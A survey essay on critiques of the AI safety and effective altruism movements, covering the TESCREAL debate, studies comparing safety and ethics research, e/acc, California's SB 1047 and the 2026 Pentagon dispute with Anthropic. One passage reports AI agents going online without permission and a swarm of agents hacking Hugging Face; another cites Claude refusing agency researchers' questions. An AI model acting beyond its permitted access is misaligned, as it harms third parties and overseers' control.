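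Shared ancestry is also weak evidence of whether an idea is true. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to study heredity, and DAIR's further reading page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists an article on how eugenics shaped the discipline. AI ethics researchers still rightly use statistics to prove that algorithms discriminate. Gebru and Torres can answer that they object to more than the ancestry, since they say racism, classism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement.

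The critics support this claim with quotations. Torres mentions leading longtermists who approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres also mentions a 1985 book in which Singer and Helga Kuhse defended killing some severely disabled newborns. The critics also point to a preoccupation with IQ. The quotations show that influential people held these views, but not how common the views are. Torres described an earlier article as a catalogue of some of the most shocking cases, and such a catalogue would look much the same whether 2% or 40% of members agreed with the quoted statements.

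The most damaging quotation came from an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list as a student in the mid-1990s. He published it in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In the email he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked this sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. In 2023 he called the email disgusting and said it had never represented his views. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in average intelligence between groups, saying he was no expert, and many readers thought this spoiled the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Bostrom's website later quoted an Oxford investigation's conclusion that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology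 was sincere.

The email is strong evidence about the atmosphere of the list, where a future leader of the field could write such a thing to people he wanted to impress. It also affects who would trust him to decide what humanity's potential is, which matters because he had argued that protecting that potential should guide policy for everyone. The email does not affect the reasoning in his papers on extinction, which never mention race.

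Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, two days after the TESCREAL paper appeared. *The Guardian* put "Eugenics on steroids" in the headline of an article about the institute's legacy. According to the institute's closing notice, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom, who resigned from Oxford, blamed bureaucracy. Bostrom's email became public more than two years after the freeze began, so it can't have caused the freeze, though it may have left the institute with fewer defenders.

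### Shared people and money

The movements do overlap, and the histories of the Singularity Institute and the FTX Future Fund show much of this. Gebru and Torres go further, saying that donors including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle of movements. The charitable gifts were much smaller. The largest on DAIR's page is $665 million from a cryptocurrency billionaire to the Future of Life Institute. A total in the tens of billions almost certainly includes investments in AI companies, which people also make for profit.

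Another difficulty is that the list of donors includes people with opposing views on AI. Moskovitz pays for research on how AI might go wrong, while Andreessen holds people who slow AI down responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Andreessen accepted the TESCREAL label with some pleasure. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* notes that his Twitter profile for a time included the word "TESCREAList". Others disown the label. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

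Critics have also applied the label very widely. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had no history in any of the seven movements, wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru's response that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. But if worrying about rogue AI is enough to make someone a member, membership can't explain the worry. Gebru also offered another explanation, that Bengio had changed his mind after talking to Tegmark, but the ideas people pick up from acquaintances can be correct.

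### One movement behind the race and the warnings

Torres divides the bundle into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers", who think it probably will. In Torres's account, the two camps imagine the same future of digital minds and space settlement and disagree mainly about the odds. Gebru finds the same pattern in the companies, where each group that warned of catastrophe went on to build what it had warned about. Musk and Thiel helped to fund DeepMind. When Google bought it, Musk and others feared that the wrong people would control AGI and founded OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff later left for similar reasons and founded Anthropic. Gebru also says that Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company the next day. Her timing is off, but Musk had registered the company about two weeks before the letter came out, which supports her argument even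 more strongly.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the concept has some use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will determine much of the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections. Outsiders need to know about such premises to follow a conversation in Silicon Valley.

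Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Effective altruists often accept the case about AI risk without wanting to become posthuman. Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop indefinitely, while Andreessen wants no delay at all. Torres answers that the two differ only about probabilities, but people who want the same future will support very different policies if only one of them expects AI to end in disaster. Grouping them as TESCREALists makes sense for someone who dislikes the future they both want, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote on a pause.

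*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which is also critical of AI executives, argues that longtermism can motivate criticism of AGI because of existential risk, or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's long-term future. The left-wing transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh rejected the TESCREAL concept more bluntly, calling it a conspiracy theory that combined contradictory ideas.

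The race may also have causes other than ideology. The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the TESCREAL account is polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Researchers at Dartmouth College were already planning machines with general intelligence in 1956, long before the extropian movement existed. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the omission. Gebru has a better answer. She thinks AI had eugenic undertones from its founders onwards, but says the link became direct only with Goertzel, who wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond the human.

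Money also explains much of the pursuit of AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, another criticism from AI ethics, points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. Transhumanist and longtermist ideas help explain why a few people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when most investors weren't interested. They explain much less about why Microsoft and Google joined in, since a firm that expects profits on that scale has reason to invest whatever it thinks about posthumans.

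### Whether the ends justify anything

Torres, a former longtermist, has given three reasons for leaving. Torres began reading scholars who weren't white men, and came to find the longtermist picture of the future impoverished. They also found the arguments in population ethics weaker than they had hoped. Finally, they read about utopian movements that turned violent. Torres argues that such movements often combined a vision of paradise with the belief that ends justify means, and that longtermism has both. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that from a great enough distance even the world wars are "mere ripples". Gebru thinks this outlook suits billionaires because it lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small matter.

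Brennan answers that Torres is really objecting to moral philosophy, where strange and repugnant thought experiments are routine. Yudkowsky did argue that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than giving an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye, but nobody will ever face this choice. Longtermist philosophers generally treat it as an embarrassment when a theory implies that they should kill people for a tiny reduction in risk, and they look for ways to avoid the conclusion. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it reaches a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that they can't say what principle they use to decide where to stop.

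Brennan is less convincing on nuclear war. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries building dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan says governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium, could not enforce one without threatening force. The point about enforcement is fair, but governments deter attacks that everyone agrees are possible, while Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war over a danger that many experts doubt. Brennan recognises elsewhere that the real disagreement is over whether the danger is real, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, with or without longtermism.

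Brennan's last argument is against Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation and to end economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% now, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on technology. This is a strong objection to the programme as Torres worded it. It doesn't apply to Gebru, who builds AI systems herself, or to the *First Monday* paper, which doesn't depend on ending growth. Brennan also never discusses eugenics, so the essay leaves the paper's central historical claim unanswered.

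### Systems with a defined purpose

The paper's remedy is to follow ordinary engineering practice and build systems for specific tasks, so that they can be tested. An engineer who knows what a bridge has to carry can test whether it will hold, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a machine meant for any task. In Gebru's best-known research, she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs in 2018 that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They could measure this because the programs had a single task with a right answer.

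The same example shows that a narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe. Those programs were well defined and still discriminated, and a face-recognition system that works perfectly may be useful to a police state. Gebru and Torres would need further rules about which purposes to allow.

The remedy Gebru and Torres propose also resembles what the most worried part of the AI safety community now wants. A company allowed to build only systems for defined tasks could not build AGI, so a law based on their paper would forbid many of the same projects as one drafted by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky would lift the ban once someone knew how to control a superintelligence, but better methods of control would not satisfy Gebru and Torres, because they object to the goal of building AGI.

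### Studies of the two communities

Three studies describe the AI safety community or its research more systematically. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. It is a qualitative study of four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student whose worry about AI, career and evidence all come from this community. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading papers on making them safe.

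A field can recruit like this and still be right, and AI ethics has its own conferences and funders. But the study weakens a common argument for AI risk, which relies on agreement among researchers. If 20 researchers agree on a forecast after reading the same forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related complaint in Transformer, a publication much friendlier to the field. It argues that by building an intellectual world outside universities, AI safety may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Ahmed has since been harsher. In the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it from American fear that China will build AGI first.

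In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller linked AI safety and AI ethics researchers who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of the links stayed within one field, compared with about half if co-authors had been chosen at random. This is a large separation, but the figure seems to cover only specialists, since it follows from the separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one leaves out everyone who had used both vocabularies.

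Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration exists because a few scientists write with a great many others. A better sign of distance between the fields is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

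*Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, examines the content of safety and ethics papers. Silva and Oduro had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model first picked out likely safety and ethics papers, then confirmed them in a second pass and recorded their methods, the harms they mention and any discussion of race. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers.

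| | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them in passing. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether the field counts a harm as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed, and they connect this to the ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe. They find a similar gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, most of which set no threshold for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do.

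Part of this result comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety and ethics. They limited safety to misuse, loss of control and similar dangers of highly capable systems, and normally counted social bias in language models as ethics. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, every paper on reducing racial harm from AI would be a safety paper. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and add a measure that doesn't depend on how they classified a paper. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three use the vocabulary of safety to describe the harm. This pattern holds even among papers showing that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English.

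The labels are reasonably reliable. A second language model's labels almost always matched the first's on which papers name Black communities, but matched less often on whether a paper was mainly about safety or ethics. The labels are based on abstracts, so they may miss papers that discuss race only in the main text.

Another of their findings fits the eugenics explanation badly. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave, and 37% of all safety papers mention no harm of any kind. Conference research on safety neglects extinction as well as race, and the habits of computer science, which rewards better benchmark scores, could explain both.

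The figures are also relevant to what Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument, the complaint that safety takes attention away from present harms. While safety papers multiplied, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers. Safety research did not shrink ethics research at these conferences, although it may still have drawn away money and the attention of journalists and politicians.

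### Whether AI ethics is further left

The leading critics are further left than the typical member of the AI safety community. Gebru attacks the power of billionaires and the exploitation of workers, and Torres has called for an end to economic growth. Silva and Oduro base their study on the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that the modern West built its idea of the human on excluding Black people. LessWrong readers, by contrast, lean liberal on social questions but have doubts about the minimum wage. DAIR and the AI Now Institute openly oppose the large AI companies, while many AI safety groups work with those companies and try to look nonpartisan.

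The politics of ordinary AI ethics researchers are much harder to determine. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their politics, but there is no comparable survey in AI ethics. What AI ethics researchers publish is mostly not radical. In Silva and Oduro's count, 42% of ethics papers are about fairness and discrimination and another 23% about privacy and surveillance, often treated as technical problems. Only 58 of the 4,226 papers are mainly about labour, and 42 about the Global South or colonialism. Work on fairness is not enough to identify a researcher's politics, since a computer scientist who designs a fairer algorithm for approving loans may be a socialist or may simply want banks to lend to everyone who will repay.

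University researchers generally lean left, so people in AI ethics probably do too. Most of the alignment researchers and effective altruists whom AE Studio surveyed also lean left, so much of the quarrel is among people who would vote for the same party. They disagree about whether to work with AI companies on better safeguards or to oppose the companies and try to reduce their power.

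## Accelerationists, the tech right and the Trump administration, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, critics on the right accused the AI safety community of trying to stifle AI companies, whereas critics on the left accuse it of serving them. The critics on the right called its members "doomers" and "effective altruists", and soon applied the second label to people who had never called themselves that. In 2023 these labels were mostly taunts that programmers and investors exchanged on social media, but by September 2026 Pentagon officials were using them in public statements.

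### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it. The name is a play on effective altruism. Its earliest known mention is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By the time *Forbes* identified him in December 2023, the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

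Verdon bases his case on physics. Entropy, or disorder, increases in the universe as a whole, and the physicist Jeremy England has proposed that life arises because living things are good at using up energy and giving it off as heat. The founders of e/acc conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building artificial general intelligence, spreading into space and using ever more energy. But a tendency in nature doesn't create a duty to further it, just as the fact that forest fires increase entropy doesn't oblige anyone to start one. Yudkowsky had made a similar leap in 1997, when he trusted a superintelligence to discover what was right and then do it.

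Most accelerationists consider the risk of extinction negligible. Their better argument about danger is that, if AI were dangerous, many competing systems would be safer than a few under government control, because rivals would keep one another in check. Whoever controlled the only powerful AI might indeed rule for ever. But competing AIs protect people only if some of the strong ones have a reason to, and AIs that keep one another in check can still harm the people caught between them.

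In the 1990s, Max More and Nick Bostrom had much the same disagreement about competition, and accelerationists have inherited More's side. They also share many of their opponents' hopes for a posthuman future, and some accept that AI might replace humanity as the dominant species. Conservatives who find posthumans repellent therefore have at least as much reason to distrust e/acc as to distrust the AI safety community.

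Andreessen brought these ideas to a wider audience. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* cites it for his view that people exaggerate the dangers of mass unemployment and extinction. In the essay he divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from rules that keep competitors out. The names come from two groups that wanted Prohibition in the United States. That October, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he wrote that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. He also described a sixty-year campaign against technology and listed "existential risk" first among its slogans, before "sustainability" and "tech ethics".

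Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing. He endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016 but was backing Donald Trump by July 2024. Texas Public Radio distinguishes accelerationists from the "tech right" of investors, executives and officials around Trump. Both want rapid development and little regulation, but the tech right is more nationalistic and wants the United States to win.

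### Staff in Congress and a coup at OpenAI

Three days before Andreessen's manifesto appeared, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy staff in Washington. The foundation had set aside about $3 million in 2022 for what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw lawmakers' attention to extinction risk and away from present harms, and steer them towards licensing rules that would benefit leading AI companies with ties to the foundation. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda.

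In December Politico added that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These reports revealed a channel of influence that most voters had never heard of, but they didn't establish that fellows had changed any particular law. Politico also found that AI companies used the same channel, with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress. It is reasonable to object to the practice as a whole, but hard to justify objecting only to the part concerned with extinction.

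On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had voted against him, left the board. Both had ties to effective altruism. Toner worked at the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up, and McCauley was on the board of an effective altruist charity. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

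Later evidence supports a more ordinary explanation, that the board had stopped trusting Altman. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days between Altman's dismissal and his return, said the board had not removed him over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and tried to push her out. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who was not known to be an effective altruist, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI's outside lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, but thought Altman's conduct had not required it.

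Effective altruism may still have made Toner and McCauley more willing to risk the company's value. Being willing to do so was in a sense their job, since OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. But many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists on a board could destroy a company worth tens of billions of dollars over a weekend.

### California's SB 1047

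In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill known as SB 1047, with the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. It was the first large legislative fight over catastrophic risk from AI. In its final form it covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. Their developers would have had to:

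- write and follow a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- leave employees free to report dangers.

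The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules, and violations that caused harm or an imminent threat would have carried the largest penalties. Wiener had already dropped proposals for a new regulator and for criminal penalties for lying to it.

The bill divided Democrats. The legislature passed it mainly with their votes, but Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed, and Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent Silicon Valley in Congress, also opposed it. It also divided Trump's supporters in the technology industry. Elon Musk endorsed it, while Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. Among AI pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

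OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that regulation was a matter for the federal government and that a state law would drive talent out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, so it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it ignored whether anyone was using a model for risky decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

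Newsom was right that computing power is a crude measure of danger, but meeting his objection would have meant covering smaller models too. Start-ups had already complained for months that SB 1047 covered too much, even though its computing threshold was meant to spare them. A year to the day after vetoing it, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

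### Sacks and Thiel

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in an essay that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already clashed with the White House that year by opposing a federal law that would have overridden state regulation of AI.

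Peter Thiel, once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, objected to the AI safety movement on religious grounds. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and newspapers obtained recordings. Thiel argued that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist, but that today's would want to stop science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of this type. He said the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising "peace and safety" under a single world government.

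Without the theology, Thiel's argument is a serious political one. Reliably stopping AI development everywhere would require an authority that could inspect data centres and overrule governments, and such an authority could become a tyranny. Bostrom, whom Thiel also attacked, had accepted pre-emptive war as a last resort. But existential risk researchers, including Greaves and MacAskill, also fear permanent tyranny. Thiel and his targets disagree about whether such a regime is more likely to come from controlling AI or from racing to build it.

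### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Someone familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Albergotti that Hegseth meant Anthropic's models. A new Pentagon strategy accepted "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military operations. By then Anthropic's model Claude was running on the government's classified networks.

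Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as the company knew, these exceptions had not affected any government mission.

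The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give it access for every lawful purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that rhetoric in the dispute included talk of building weapons rather than "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the Pentagon's final offer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top research official, called him a liar with a "God-complex", and the next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quotes a statement from that day about "Leftwing nut jobs" at the company.

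Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an enemy might sabotage. In his post, reproduced in the EA Forum thread *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military decisions, and called its terms of service "defective altruism".

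The label didn't fit the dispute well, because neither exception is distinctively effective altruist. Any civil libertarian might object to mass surveillance, and Albergotti said autonomous weapons aren't what many AI safety researchers fundamentally worry about. One commenter on the forum had "never been more proud" to be an effective altruist, but another pointed out that Anthropic didn't oppose such weapons on principle and only thought the technology wasn't ready.

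Hegseth had a point about who should decide. Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, but still thought Congress should set the limits on AI in war, rather than a company's terms of service. But the Pentagon could have enforced its view by buying from someone else. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours and said it had secured the protections Anthropic wanted. If that is true, the Pentagon could accept the terms and was punishing Anthropic for arguing about them in public.

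Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits, and the courts disagreed. The table compares the rulings, based mainly on Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | Federal district court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
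| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic tamper with Claude? | It has no backdoor into models the government is running | It trains Claude and could in theory push updates |
| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish criticism | Because contract talks had failed |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's conduct contradicted its fears. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The appeals court gave more weight to evidence about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had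 said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but they thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

Hegseth celebrated with a post that began "Confirmed" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

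### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration turned on the whole movement that September. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind also made their departures public. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone online without permission, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei then published an essay urging companies to slow down. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Altman wanted federal safety requirements, and that Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed independent oversight and a slower pace.

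Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, and he told a technology conference, speaking through the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the robots "will not be taking over". In posts collected in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change.

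A Pentagon account run by Michael's office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and, later, "No dooming". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Michael calls the push for AI safety the product of a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy. Later that month, a White House memo attacked the movement as globalist and cult-like, according to an Axios report cited in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

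Friendly media joined in. The *New York Post* described effective altruists as "woke elitists" who believe in open borders. It also ran a story about the girlfriend of Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. She writes about sex and has an account on the subscription site OnlyFans. *Mother Jones* noted that the story barely mentioned Soares's work.

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argues that the campaign was an attempt to discredit a broader public anxiety before it led to legislation. She adds that the administration feared losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI companies were holding up. Effective altruism was a convenient target, but it can't explain the warnings by itself. Musk and Altman, neither of whom is an effective altruist, were also calling for restraint that month. Altman had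 survived an attempt to oust him that his supporters blamed on the movement.

### Self-interest

Sacks and Michael both say AI companies spread fear to profit from regulation. Michael told Fox News that a "coordinated campaign" was scaring people into decisions that would benefit established companies. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the warnings to Sam Bankman-Fried's promise to give his fortune away to protect humanity. According to Free Press Journal's summary, Sankar argues that effective altruists use lofty language to hide self-interest.

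Safety rules can favor established companies. An audit costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens the small one more, and a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that Anthropic sells to start-ups and had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 similarly covered newly built models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so if compliance had cost $1 million a model, it would have added less than 1% to the training cost. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if such rules mainly benefited established companies.

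The charge is stronger against particular people than against the movement. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and might have gained from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake. A larger conflict of interest is coming. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicts that the IPO will bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so charities that hope for some of it may find it harder to oppose the company.

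A person with a financial interest can still be right, so none of this is a reason to ignore the warnings. Sacks's theory also can't explain why Coxon attacked his own employer, or why Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms when it stood to lose the Pentagon's business. The people making the charge have interests too. Palantir sells AI to the military, Huang's company sells AI chips, and Andreessen helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who favour regulation.

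### Elitism

Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives", and Sankar accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Their best evidence is that a few billionaires funded much of the field and that, as Politico showed, some of the money reached Congress through fellowships. Forlini cites the 2024 EA Survey, whose respondents were highly educated, 75% white, 68.8% male and 32.4 years old on average.

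On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* similarly argues that effective altruism, especially its longtermist form, appeals to the very rich because it excuses their wealth as a step towards a more just future. But it also says that effective altruists overlap with the right-wing technologists attacking them, and names Thiel and Musk as funders of parts of the movement.

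In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer defends effective altruism by its results. He describes tens of thousands of people who have donated $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with an administration that cut foreign aid. The White House memo had accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a dig at its work on animal welfare. Singer's figures are good evidence against that accusation but weak evidence against the charge of elitism, because people can save many lives and still have too much say over AI policy.

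Cremer and Kemp made that charge more carefully in 2021, and wanted citizens to deliberate about which risks to take. The administration has not proposed this. Trump wanted a strong president to decide instead of experts and companies, which moves the decision to a different small group.

### Left-wing bias

Yáñez-Richards reports that Sankar has compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The milder charge, that effective altruists lean left, is correct, since seven in ten of them say they do. Conservatives have reason to notice this when a movement proposes to advise governments or train the models everyone uses.

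Whether these political leanings affect the product or the policy is a separate question. In October 2025, Amodei responded to the charge of bias in Claude by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Claude less politically biased than most of its main rivals. On policy, the fight over SB 1047 is better evidence than survey answers. Pelosi opposed the bill and Musk supported it, the reverse of what one would expect if safety rules were a left-wing project.

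Anthropic is an odd symbol of the anti-military left. It boasts that it was the first leading AI company on classified networks, and says it supports every lawful use of AI for national security apart from its two exceptions. Duffy notes that hours after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with help from Anthropic's tools.

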